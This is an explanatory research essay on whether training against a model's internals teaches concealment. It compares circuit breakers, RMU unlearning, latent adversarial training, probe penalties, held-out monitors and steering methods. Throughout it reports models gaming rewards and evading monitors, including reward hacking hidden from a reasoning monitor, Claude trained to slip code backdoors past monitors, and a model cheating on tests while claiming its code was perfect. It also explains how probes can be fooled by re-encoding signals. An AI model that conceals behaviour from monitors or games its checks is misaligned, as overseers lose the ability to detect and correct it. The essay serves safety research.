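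Zou and colleagues found that the defended Llama 3's similarity to the original model's activations fell sharply from layer 10 onward, sometimes before the model had generated a word. The activations also often became much longer, although the loss does not require this. Zou and colleagues make a strong claim of removal when they describe their aim as eliminating "intrinsic model hazards," by which they mean the ability to produce harmful outputs at all.

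### Latent adversarial training: practicing under disturbance

In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it to handle them, so they can fix only the failures they find. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) used an example to explain why it might help to disturb activations instead. In the example, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic problem that nobody can solve, so no tester can write that input. But if the model has an internal switch that the solution flips, an adversary with access to the activations can flip it without solving the problem.

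Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this idea on images and text. They split the network into a first part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. The training problem is

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct output for x, L is an ordinary loss on outputs, and the sum runs over the training examples. The vector δ is a disturbance to the activations, and ε limits its size. In each round, an inner step follows the gradient to find the δ within that limit that makes the output worst. An outer step then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right output anyway.

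Casper and colleagues first planted trojans (also called backdoors), which are hidden responses to particular triggers. They then trained the models further on clean data, using different methods to see which removed the trojans. For an image classifier with eight trojans, latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and resistance, both to the trojans and to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. The results for text were less consistent. In Llama-2-7B-chat, it removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another, and every method they tried made trojans more entrenched under some settings. They chose the layer to perturb by hand, and warn that the wrong layer can make the method worse than ordinary adversarial training.

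This version is untargeted, since the inner step looks for any failure. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a particular failure to look for. Each of their examples pairs a prompt x with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ỹ:

inner step: choose δ to minimize L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

outer step: choose θ to minimize L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

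The inner step now finds the disturbance that best elicits the harmful answer, and the outer step trains the model to give the safe answer despite it. The researchers disturbed only the prompt's activations, usually at several layers at once. Between rounds, they trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

After refusal training alone, Llama-3-8B could still be jailbroken by prefilling 25% of the time and by an automated prompt search 27% of the time. Adding latent adversarial training and a similar disturbance to the input vectors reduced these rates to 5% and 1%, while the MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.2%. On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2, a defense that searches for adversarial text during training, on all but one measure with less than a seven-hundredth of the computation.

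They also tried, without knowing the triggers, to remove backdoors that other researchers had planted in five models. A separate model rated the answers given when a trigger was present, with higher scores for safer answers. For one trigger, ordinary preference training raised the score from −10.1 to −4.3, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.5. For another, preference training alone made the backdoor slightly stronger.

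Unlearning was harder. Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training to RMU and to an older technique, then retrained the finished models on just two examples of hazardous text for up to 20 steps. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models made without latent adversarial training and 59.9% in models made with it. The method helped, but most of the lost performance still returned after very little retraining, so by that measure the capability had not been removed very thoroughly. The researchers call it surprisingly easy to bring the knowledge back.

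Stronger attacks have since got past defenses of all these kinds.

### The argument in four claims

The papers that introduced these three methods appeared before Mowshowitz wrote his rule, so none of them addresses it directly. Anyone who wants to exempt the methods has to assemble the argument from what the researchers wrote and from their loss functions. The argument makes four claims: the loss contains no detector for the model to satisfy, training does not reward the model for completing the harmful task, the opponent is an outside attacker rather than the model itself, and the tools that auditors will need later still work after training.

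| Claim | Circuit breakers | RMU | Latent adversarial training | Do the papers say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector in the loss | Yes, but the loss measures similarity to old activations | Yes, but the loss measures distance from a fixed point | Yes, the loss depends only on outputs | Partly, for circuit breakers |
| No reward for the harmful task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the losses imply it |
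| The opponent is outside the model | Yes, as tested | Yes | Only for jailbreaks | Yes, for circuit breakers and RMU |
| Audit tools stay out of training | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a doubt about side effects | Partly, mostly by example |

### Is there really no detector?

Under Wehner and Fritz's probe penalty, the model could improve its score by changing the activations that a frozen classifier read. Defense-side methods don't score the model with such a classifier. Whoever assembles the data decides which texts are harmful, and the model can't change those labels. Zou and colleagues draw a related distinction when they describe a probe as a way of reading activations and rerouting as a way of controlling them. They don't argue that control is harder to game, so that step in the case is a reconstruction.

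Still, the argument has some merit. To keep both parts of its loss low, a circuit-broken model has to change its activations on harmful text and leave them alone on harmless text, so it must be able to tell the two apart. Training therefore favors recognizing harmful text well, whereas a probe penalty favors blurring the same difference, at least in the direction the probe reads.

An obvious objection is that similarity to the old activations is itself a fixed measurement, and so an interpretability system by Byrnes's broad definition. And a model can satisfy it cheaply. Suppose the old activation is a vector a, and the model adds to it some junk b, at right angles to a and k times as long. The similarity between the old vector and the new one is then

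cos(a, a + b) = 1 / √(1 + k²)

With k = 10 this is about 0.1, so the loss has fallen by nine-tenths. But a is still fully present, and anyone who knows b can subtract it to recover a. Zou and colleagues observed longer activations, as one would expect if their models did something like this, although the increase could have another cause. RMU practically requires this kind of change, since its target is a large, fixed vector.

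The objection succeeds against the claim that training removes the capability, because a low rerouting loss is no evidence that the information is gone. The phrase "intrinsic model hazards" overstates what this loss can achieve.

It does less damage to the claim that these methods don't teach concealment. Concealment requires the harmful behavior to continue, and adding junk doesn't help it continue. A transformer rescales its activations before each layer reads them, so with k = 10 the old vector would reach the next layer at about a tenth of its former strength, mixed with much stronger junk. To write out the harmful answer, the model would need to subtract the junk in a later layer. The layers after 20 are frozen during training, so they can't learn to do this. The layers between 10 and 20 could, but the loss wouldn't reward them for it, and the second measurement at layer 20 would penalize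 the restored activations. Cheating on this loss would therefore most likely produce suppression, where the model still has the capability but can't use it.

Latent adversarial training avoids this objection because its loss does not directly measure the activations. But a model might also meet this objective too easily, by becoming insensitive to small perturbations at the layers where the adversary operates without becoming any safer against other attacks. The results vary enough with the choice of layer to suggest that this is a real danger.

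### Roger's prediction

Fabien Roger, who wrote the unlearning study with Deeb, raised a different doubt about circuit breakers in 2024. He thought they could plausibly work only by training the model to classify a prompt as harmful and then scramble its own activations. If so, the detector was inside the model instead of in the loss, and a developer could get the same protection by training a probe and stopping the model whenever the probe fired. Roger gave a 70% chance that a good probe, with the same data, would match or beat circuit breakers.

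Zou and colleagues then compared circuit breakers with probes trained on the same texts. They used the probes to check every token of the model's answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token looked harmful. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold so that both methods refused about the same number of harmless requests. The figures below are average compliance with harmful requests over five settings.

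| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With a small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Roger looked through the code, spent a day running his own experiments, and marked his prediction false. The result is even clearer because the attackers did not know about the probes or try to evade them. But the gap is not enormous, since the neural-network probe beat circuit breakers on Mistral in two of the five settings.

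Roger conceded that his prediction was wrong but kept much of the skepticism behind it. He expects that probes tuned as carefully as Zou and colleagues tuned rerouting would do equally well. The comparison was also between a simple classifier and a method that adjusts weights in 21 layers. But when Roger tried a classifier that also adjusted weights in the model, it did worse than the plain linear probe, possibly because he hadn't tuned it enough.

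He also noticed that the defended Llama 3 usually just refused at the start in his tests, whereas the paper presents a model that breaks off when it starts to say something harmful. This fits his idea of an internal classifier quite well. So the failed prediction shows that circuit breakers are a better defense than an ordinary probe, but it doesn't show that they work by a different principle.

An internal classifier would not bring back the original problem, however, because the prohibition is on training against a detector, and this training would build one. In a comment on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, one of RMU's developers wondered whether even RMU still counted as unlearning, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better name. The reply described refusal as a classifier in front of a capability, and circuit breaking as interference with the capability itself. If Roger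 is right about the mechanism, circuit breakers partly classify and partly interfere with the capability.

### No reward for the harmful task

This seems the strongest of the four claims, although none of the papers makes it. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, training rewarded the hack and penalized only its visibility. On harmful text, the loss in rerouting and RMU has only a disruption term and none for correctly predicting the next word of a bomb recipe, so training would not reward a model for finding a hidden way to write the recipe.

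Targeted latent adversarial training updates the model's weights only for defense, even though half of its procedure tries to produce harmful answers. That half, the inner step, changes only the perturbation δ, which the algorithm discards after each round. The outer step updates the weights to favor the safe answer. The unlearning experiments had no safe answers, so the outer step instead made the hazardous text less likely or scrambled the model's activations on it.

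The claim depends heavily on which harmless text is used. Li and colleagues wanted unrelated articles in their retain set because preserving closely related knowledge interfered with the forgetting. Training a model to remain excellent at virology puts some pressure on it to keep any dangerous biology that helps with virology, even if dangerous answers are never rewarded. Their models avoided this conflict because they became worse at virology, which a company selling a model to biologists might not accept.

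The argument also covers only the defensive training. Developers often train a model further, and a later stage that rewards success at hacking tasks, for example, would reward the model for getting around its circuit breakers. The model would then be in much the same position as the one in Baker and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues recommend applying unlearning last, just before deployment. They had in mind customers who fine-tune a model through its developer, but the same order would also protect against this problem.

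### Whether the opponent is an attacker or the model

Li and colleagues explicitly assume an outside adversary who uses the model over the internet and sees only its outputs. Zou and colleagues also specify an outside adversary, and they limit their claims to an attacker trying to extract content that the model should never produce.

The case for a difference in kind doesn't hold for latent adversarial training in general. Casper and colleagues use disturbances to the activations to stand in for whatever developers have failed to foresee, including trojans already in the model. They say they are not defending against someone who can access the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues present their backdoor results as a possible answer to "sleeper agents," models that behave well until they encounter a cue such as the date. Jermyn's proposal was aimed from the start at deception by a model that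 behaves well because it realizes it is in training. He expected the method to work only if it began early, since "once the model is deceptive its really game-over."

Whether the opponent is a terrorist or the model itself seems to matter because it affects what else the developers can check. They can recognize an extracted nerve-agent recipe by reading it, but they might have little besides the probe for detecting a deceptive model. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in the same way in both cases, and a model can learn to conceal something without intending to.

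The extension that Zou and colleagues suggest at the end of their experiments on software agents deserves more caution than they give it. They write that circuit breakers might reduce power-seeking or dishonesty, and that this could be as simple as changing the training examples. To do this, developers would need texts on which the model is being dishonest. False statements aren't enough, because a model can process one without lying. If developers chose the examples with a probe for deception, the detector would again influence training, this time through the data. They would then have trouble telling whether the model had stopped lying or was lying through some other internal mechanism.

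### Tools left out of training

Li and colleagues demonstrated this claim without arguing for it. They fitted their probes only after RMU training had ended, so the probes were a held-out measure. Zou and colleagues say that circuit breakers combine easily with existing monitors. They also propose a new monitor, a probe that detects when a circuit breaker activates so that the system can stop and explain the refusal.

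The distinction is valid but limited. If a tool's readings never entered the loss, training has not selected against them. But these methods move activations a great deal, so a probe fitted before training may no longer match where the information is represented. Developers would have to fit new probes, which is inconvenient but manageable as long as the information is still readable.

It is an open question whether latent adversarial training differs in kind from training against a detector. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* asked why the method wouldn't push a model to make its internals "more encrypted," since scrambled internals are also hard for an adversary to manipulate. Jermyn agreed that this pressure exists but hoped that training would reach real robustness more easily than encryption. Another commenter suggested that the outcome might depend on the adversary's strength,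 since training against a weak one could teach the model only to put its bad circuits where that adversary can't find them. This is the same worry Yudkowsky has about optimizing against a detector, even though the loss in latent adversarial training doesn't include one.

The limited evidence available does not show encryption. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation* compared three models and found that latent adversarial training had spread refusal over more components of the activations. But a refusal direction computed from the model trained this way was also the most effective at switching off refusal in all three models, so researchers could still find how the model represented refusal. However, this training encourages refusal, so it put no pressure on the model to make refusal hard to find.

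## The view that the conditions decide

Some researchers think the result of training on a model's internals depends on a few features of the setup, though they disagree about which matter most. They reject both a ban on such training and a general exemption for defenses. Their reasons are that a loss without a detector can still push a model to scramble its activations, as the doubts about latent adversarial training show, and that a loss with a detector might mostly teach good behavior.

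### Is training on internals a special case?

Neel Nanda points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that developers never train directly on what they want, only on a proxy such as a rater's approval of an answer. By current convention, training on behavior is fine, training on the chain of thought is bad, and nobody bothers with internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for the difference and calls the extra suspicion of internals an "isolated demand for rigor." He also thinks developers could learn things from internals that they can't learn from behavior, such as whether a model acted well for the right reasons or only because it knew it was in training.

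*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a reply by Bronson Schoen, who thinks that training on internals leaves developers nowhere further to look. If training on behavior hides a fault, they can still look further upstream, at the written reasoning and then at the internals. Nanda answers that there are several ways to examine internals. If linear probes break, nonlinear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. Schoen's point still seems a good reason for extra care with internals, but it supports a ban only if these tools all fail together.

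They also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to use any method that improves their models until somebody shows that it causes hiding, and considers this backwards. Nanda thinks that showing this would be easy, and that it would be harder to show that the broken tool was useful in the first place.

Nanda's most useful idea is that an intervention doesn't need to be nearly as robust if the model has an acceptable alternative to defeating it. Gradient descent tends to find whichever change is easiest, so the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn. If the model can do well only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust.

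According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy pointed out that in OpenAI's experiment on written reasoning, Baker and colleagues deliberately let the monitor see the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. Levy suggests that if the monitor had seen everything, solving the problem honestly might have been easier. Nobody ran that version, but the same essay describes an Anthropic experiment that makes the suggestion plausible. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put backdoors in code without alerting monitors. The model learned to use its reasoning to get backdoors past a monitor of the code alone, or past one that focused on the reasoning. When it faced both monitors at once, it couldn't do so without setting off the reasoning monitor.

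Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining than about frozen ones. If a model evades a frozen probe by moving its representation of lying, a fresh probe can probably still find that representation after training. If developers instead refit the probe every 100 steps, the new probe finds the representation each time it moves, and the penalty pushes it to move again. The model could end up not lying, or it could end up representing lying in a form no linear probe can read, like the two activations whose signs had to be compared. Nanda thinks refitting would probably make the technique more effective, but that it puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable."

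One commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that a model that has already moved its representation in a way that a linear probe can follow will probably do so again, so refitting the probe carries roughly the same risk as before. The commenter would also let the gradient pass through the construction of the probe, so that the model gains nothing by merely moving a representation. Another commenter doubted that rewards are safer than gradients, because a gradient through one probe may teach the model to fool only that probe, while a model that learns from rewards may find evasions that work on many. None of them cites an experiment that settles these questions.

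Nanda also asks how much there is to lose. In early 2026 he knew of no lie detector that he trusted, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its audits experimental. Apart from probes for misuse, he said, the field hadn't yet shown that model internals are useful for anything important. That's a fair challenge to anyone who treats interpretability as a proven test set. But a lie detector too unreliable for audits is also a poor training signal, since a model can satisfy it without becoming honest.

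### Byrnes and the separation of beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes accepts the prohibition for today's language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he makes an exception only for interpretability so good that no bad thought could escape detection, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks the human brain trains on readings of its own internals. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so some part of the brain must turn a belief into a reward signal.

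He explains this by saying that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In his simplified model, desires are a linear function of beliefs. If b is the vector of activations that represents a plan, the plan's value is

V(b) = d · b

where d holds the learned desires. A positive V means that the plan seems good, and a negative V that it seems bad. Errors in prediction train the part of the system that produces b, while rewards train d. The interpretability tool reads b and helps to set the reward. When it penalizes a deceptive plan, the plan loses value, but no gradient changes how the system represents deception. In Byrnes's words, "The loop doesn't close."

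Current language models have no such division. The same weights hold what a model knows and what it tends to do, and a reward can change any of them, including those that produce the activations a probe reads. A commenter suggested using gradient routing, which confines chosen updates to chosen weights, so that these rewards would change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter conceded that such weights may not exist, and that developers might have to build the division in from the start of training. The model might also find a more roundabout way to defeat the tool.

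A week after publishing the post, Byrnes updated it to describe a flaw in his argument. The system might already have two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. Training doesn't create the undetectable plan or push the system toward it in advance. But if the system happens to try that plan, it escapes the penalty, and training makes the plan more likely next time. The system could also reach the undetectable plan gradually, through partly evasive plans that earn partial rewards.

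Byrnes still considers his design much less obviously doomed than the usual one, because rewards can't directly create an evasive plan that the system doesn't already have. This is less reassuring for a very capable system, which would probably have many such plans. The frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used gives an ordinary language model some of the same protection, but the model could still by chance produce text that the probes misjudge.

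### Measures that resemble nothing in training

Developers can't apply Byrnes's design to the models they have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has a rule they could follow now. He says they should keep some test of what a model is really thinking out of training, and that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either." Keeping a second probe in reserve wouldn't be enough to satisfy this rule, because two linear probes for deception at neighboring layers are quite similar.

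The quotation comes from *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a report on 2026 experiments at the research group Aether. The report strongly agrees with Kokotajlo, but its results suggest that his rule is hard to follow. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, a few dozen times on programming problems where it could cheat by writing in the answer to a visible test. In most runs they used one monitor to penalize the model and tracked how the others changed. Some monitors were probes, and others were language models that read the model's text. The researchers measured each monitor by d′, the difference, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion scores it gave to cheating and to honest work.

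Training against a probe lowered d′ for all the language-model monitors. Training against a weak language-model monitor tended to lower it for the probes, while training against a strong one seemed to improve most of the other monitors. In one run against a weak monitor, the model learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This misled the weak monitors, and the probes could no longer tell cheating from honest work at all. One strong monitor still rated the cheating as suspicious, but it began to rate honest solutions as suspicious too, because they contained the same claims, and its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25.

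These results come from small samples from one model in one environment, but they are still a problem for Kokotajlo's rule, because a probe and a reader of text look about as different as two monitors can be. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted even the direction of these effects beforehand. Developers who want to rely on a held-out measure therefore need some evidence that it still works under the particular training they are doing. Aether also suggests checking such measures a few times during training, since they tend to fail gradually, but warns against tuning the training to improve them.

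### Altering activations without scoring them

Developers can also use a model's internals by changing its activations during training and removing the change afterwards. No detector scores the model, so it can't get a better score by hiding something.

Two methods of this kind can be used against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Here the model has an alternative, which is to learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in other areas. That outcome is still not good, but the problem is much more contained.

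Casademunt and colleagues introduced the first method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025. It deletes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. If v is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction, each activation h becomes

h − (v · h)v

Later layers then receive nothing along v, so the model can't fit the examples better by strengthening the concept along v. Nanda, who worked on CAFT, presents it as support for his idea about the easiest path, though he says only that this "seems to somewhat work." The concept could return along another direction, so the method depends on the narrow lesson being easier to learn than that.

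Preventative steering does the reverse and adds the unwanted trait. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy or malice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can extract these vectors automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. In a comparison of several methods, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. For each pair, the researchers averaged the activations over each set of answers and took the difference between the two averages. They averaged the five differences to get a vector v. During training, they replaced h with h + αv at every token, with α set to 1 or 5. In a 28-layer model, they did this at layer 20.

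A simplified calculation shows why adding a malice vector during training can prevent malice. Suppose the examples fit best when the activation has strength s along v, and let m be the part of this strength that the model's own weights supply, starting from zero. If developers add the vector at strength α, training drives m + α toward s, so m ends near s − α. If α equals s, training doesn't push m away from zero, and the trait disappears when developers remove the vector. Subtracting the vector during training would instead leave m near s + α, so the finished model would have more of the trait than if developers had done nothing.

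Unlike a probe penalty, this doesn't reward the model for hiding the trait. When v already supplies the trait, adding more of it, visibly or not, doesn't help the model fit the examples. But v has to capture the trait well, because the model can still learn whatever v misses. The right α is also hard to know in advance. If it's too small, the model learns some of the trait, and if it's too large, training pushes the weights toward the opposite trait.

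Changing the intended trait successfully doesn't show that the model is safe. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that Chen and Arditi, who favored preventative steering because models keep their abilities, had not tested whether the models still refuse harmful requests. Studies of steering in finished models give some reason to check, since they found that changing one trait can make a model less likely to refuse such requests, even when the change works as intended.

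The trait may also survive in some contexts. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares preventative steering to inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model to misbehave during training. The model is then following an instruction when it misbehaves, so the training is less likely to make it worse in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation prompting can leave models that pass standard evaluations but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the training context. Steering may have a similar weakness. Users can't add the steering vector through a prompt, but an ordinary prompt might push the activations in the same direction.

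### Goodfire's proposal to choose what a model learns

Goodfire wants to control learning in much finer detail. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes that developers look at what each training example would teach a model and choose which lessons to keep. His example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

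To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, many of which people or models can label in plain English. Let fᵢ be the direction of feature i, zᵢⱼ its strength at token j, and gⱼ the gradient in the residual stream at that token. Over n tokens, the feature's share of the update is

aᵢ = (1/n) · Σ zᵢⱼ (fᵢ · gⱼ)

A share far from zero means the example would strongly affect that feature. McGrath imagines a language model reading the labels on these features, consulting a written constitution, and deciding what the model in training should learn.

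In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath says that the obvious way to carry out the decision, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails. The examples still reward talking like a pirate, so training builds the habit in other parts of the network, such as later layers. He calls this fighting backprop (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). CAFT also deletes directions, but it has a better chance of working when the examples don't require the unwanted concept. For example, a model doesn't need general malice to predict insecure code, but it does have to talk like a pirate to predict pirate talk.

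Goodfire says it has found ways to change the gradient that training hasn't got around so far. It has not published most of them, partly for commercial reasons and partly, McGrath says, so that the company can pull back if the research turns out to be dangerous. McGrath's public examples of working with gradient descent include inoculation prompting, and his colleague Dan Balsam adds preventative steering.

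Critics doubt that choosing parts of the gradient avoids the old problem. In *goodfire and training on interpretability*, one of them argues that it helps only if developers can correctly interpret every part. Since they can't, "The selection pressure just goes into the parts that you don't know about." One can make this more exact by writing the gradient as

g = g_keep + g_reject + g_unknown

where g_unknown is whatever the features fail to explain. If developers delete g_reject and apply the rest, any push toward pirate talk in g_unknown still gets through at every step. After enough steps, the model could talk like a pirate through features that nobody has labeled, and the labeled ones would show nothing wrong.

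The objection is right about simple deletion, and McGrath's own explanation of why deletion fails is much the same. The objection is weaker against preventative steering, which reduces the pressure to learn the trait instead of blocking some of the ways a model could learn it. Outsiders can't tell how well the objection applies to Goodfire's unpublished methods.

In *themanxloiner's shortform*, themanxloiner asked whether Goodfire's $150 million funding round was a big deal. A critic replied that there was now a company whose whole value lay in measuring misalignment and training against the measurement. The critic also defended the slow cycle of training, evaluating and adjusting that McGrath wants to replace, arguing that it is one of the best assurances that nobody has optimized a model's internals to look good.

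McGrath takes the worry about test sets seriously. He proposes to train with faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and save slower ones, such as activation oracles and automated interpretability agents, for testing. He admits that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how different they can be. Aether's results suggest that even quite different monitors can fail together. McGrath says he would endorse training on internals for a leading model only after finding a strong solution to this problem. Balsam said in the interview that he wouldn't currently recommend using it to make a model less deceptive. Goodfire is therefore more cautious in practice than its critics feared, though this depends on a commercial company keeping to its own standard.

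### Where the three defenses stand

These writers come closest to agreeing on two conditions. The model should have an acceptable way to score well that is easier than evasion, and developers should keep some measure that training hasn't compromised. Nanda puts more weight on the first condition and Kokotajlo on the second. Nanda would also avoid refitting a tool during training. Both he and Goodfire worry less about faults such as clumsy code or hallucinations than about deception. Byrnes doesn't want rewards to change the activations that a tool reads. Circuit breakers, RMU and latent adversarial training all fail that condition, because each can change the weights that produce those activations.

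Circuit breakers meet the other conditions fairly well when the target is harmful answers. A model can satisfy the loss by refusing or by producing nonsense, and either is acceptable. The comparison with the old activations stays fixed throughout training, and developers can check the result by attacking the model and reading what it writes. The case for circuit breakers is much weaker when the target is dishonesty, because developers can't reliably check for it that way.

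RMU also has a fixed target and gives the model an easy way to meet it. Choosing the held-out measure is difficult. Li and colleagues' probes seem to qualify because they played no part in training, but they read the same activations that RMU disturbs, which makes them too similar to it by Kokotajlo's stricter standard. A relearning test would be a better choice.

Latent adversarial training also gives the model an easy alternative, which is to give a safe answer. But its adversary adapts to the model in every round, much like a probe that developers keep retraining. By Nanda's reasoning, this should make the defense stronger and also put more pressure on how the model represents harmful behavior. That pressure applies to how easily someone can steer the activations, which is different from how easily someone can read them. Developers would need to fit fresh probes to find out whether the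 model had also become harder to read.

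## What each objective rewards

The two camps disagree first about what the training objective rewards. The warning against training on internals applies fully if the objective rewards a model for keeping its harmful behavior and changing only the activations that a detector reads, but applies much less if it doesn't. A network small enough to solve by hand shows how much depends on the exact objective.

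### A network with two activations

Let x be a harmful signal, which is +1 when the input calls for the harmful behavior and −1 when it doesn't. The network turns x into two activations and then into an output:

h = (a·x, b·x)

y = a·x + 0.5·b·x

Training can change a and b but not the readout weights, which are 1 and 0.5. At the start, a = 1 and b = 0.5, so y = 1.25x. A detector reads only the first activation, and the penalty for triggering it is a².

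Suppose that training applies this penalty and also rewards the network for its original output. The loss is

L = (a + 0.5b − 1.25)² + λ·a²

For any positive λ, this loss reaches its minimum of zero only at a = 0, b = 2.5. There the output is again 1.25x but the detector detects nothing, so the solution is concealment.

If the reward for the output is removed and the penalty is kept, the loss no longer depends on b, which stays at 0.5 while a shrinks to zero. The output falls to 0.25x, a fifth of its original strength. A new probe can still read x from the second activation, but only because the detector never covered that part of the signal; training hasn't moved anything there. The detector and the penalty are the same as before, so the earlier evasion came from the reward for the output.

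Circuit breakers penalize similarity to the old activations, which here were (x, 0.5x). The new activations could be (−0.5x, x), which are at right angles to the old ones, so the rerouting loss is zero. The output is −0.5x + 0.5x = 0, so the behavior has stopped. But x is still perfectly readable, and it is twice as strong in the second activation as before. A linear probe fitted to the first activation before training would now get the sign of x wrong on every input.

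The output vanishes partly because the readout weights (1, 0.5) happen to point the same way as the old activations, so anything at right angles to those activations adds nothing to the output. If both readout weights were 1, the original output would be 1.5x and the rerouted one 0.5x, so a third of the harmful signal would remain. The later layers of a real model read activations along many directions, so a low rerouting loss doesn't by itself guarantee that the behavior stops.

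RMU, the method from *The WMDP Benchmark*, pushes the activations to one fixed vector c. To let the toy network reach it, give each activation a constant term, so that h = (a·x + p, b·x + q). Averaged over the two values of x, the squared distance to c is

a² + b² + (p − c₁)² + (q − c₂)²

This is zero only if a and b are both zero. Harmful and harmless inputs then produce identical activations at this layer, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart there. An earlier layer may still compute x, since the loss doesn't include that layer's activations.

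| Objective | Activations after training | Output | Fresh probe at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize a², reward the old output | (0, 2.5x) | 1.25x | Reads x |
| Penalize a² only | (0, 0.5x) | 0.25x | Reads x |
| Forbid similarity to the old activations | (−0.5x, x) | 0 | Reads x |
| Push to a fixed vector | c | The same for every x | Reads nothing |

Forbidding a direction still lets the network carry x along any other direction, while fixing a destination leaves no room for x. Zou and colleagues tried both and found that forbidding similarity gave the best balance between robustness and preserved ability, although it is the less strict objective. The fixed random vector needed extensive tuning of its length. They also suggest sending harmful activations to a meaningful destination, such as the refusal direction or the end-of-text token, but they left this to future work.

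The difference between a direction and a destination also matters less for removal than the table suggests. Suppose an attacker retrains the last two networks to produce 1.25x, using gradient descent on the squared error with a step size of 0.1. Each step closes a quarter of the gap, so ten steps restore 94% of the harmful signal. Both networks recover equally fast, because the calculation depends only on how the output responds to x, and in both it starts with no response at all. A fresh probe easily distinguishes the two networks, but judged by how much retraining is needed to regain the capability, neither has lost it, because the earlier layers still supply x. If those layers had lost x, retraining a and b would not restore the capability.

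This toy model can show which outcomes an objective rewards, but not which of them gradient descent finds in a network with billions of weights. Even here, rerouting has infinitely many perfect solutions. The toy model also has no noise, so at a = b = 0.01 a probe could read x without error even though the part of the RMU loss that depends on x is only 0.0002. In a real model, ordinary variation might hide such a faint signal. Knowledge of how to make a nerve agent is also very different from a single number that is either present in a layer or absent from it.

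### When the task still needs the signal

Researchers at Goodfire have worked out the concealment case for larger networks. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, start with a two-layer linear network that receives several useful inputs and one unwanted input, u. A projection P deletes the directions that carry u, which amounts to an extremely strong penalty on them, and training continues with P held fixed. The weights W_u that write u into the activations then change at the rate

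dW_u/dt = −(P·w) · E[δ·u]

Here w is the output layer's weights on the activations, δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and E is the average over examples. The new encoding grows in the direction P·w, which the output layer already uses and the projection does not remove. The factor E[δ·u] sets how fast it grows, and is large when information about u would reduce the network's errors and zero when it wouldn't.

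The toy network follows the same rule. Once a is gone, the output is 0.25x where the task rewards 1.25x. The output falls short by x, so with the squared error above, δ is −2x. The readout weight on the second activation is 0.5, so b starts to grow at a rate of 0.5 × 2 = 1. If nothing rewards the old output, no error correlates with x, and b does not change.

Fel and colleagues tried to remedy this in a small nonlinear network by finding and deleting the new encoding too, refitting the projection at different intervals. The best possible accuracy on the task was 80.6%, or 65.2% without the unwanted input. When refits were at least 20 steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time, and a linear probe could explain at least 90% of the variation in u. The rebuilt encoding shared its directions with useful features, so deleting it reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing.

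With refits every 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation. But the network still encoded u. Its accuracy stayed at 80% after a fresh deletion, and a small neural-network probe explained 99% of the variation. The signal had moved into something close to a product of u and a useful feature, which a linear probe can't detect for the same reason it can't detect whether two signs agree. Nanda feared that constant refitting would do this, though the result comes from a single run of a toy model.

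The model also needed the nonlinear block above the projection to read the hidden code. When the researchers removed that block, the code remained but accuracy fell to 50%, because a linear output layer can't decode a product. So a surviving signal restores the behavior only if later layers can convert it into a usable form.

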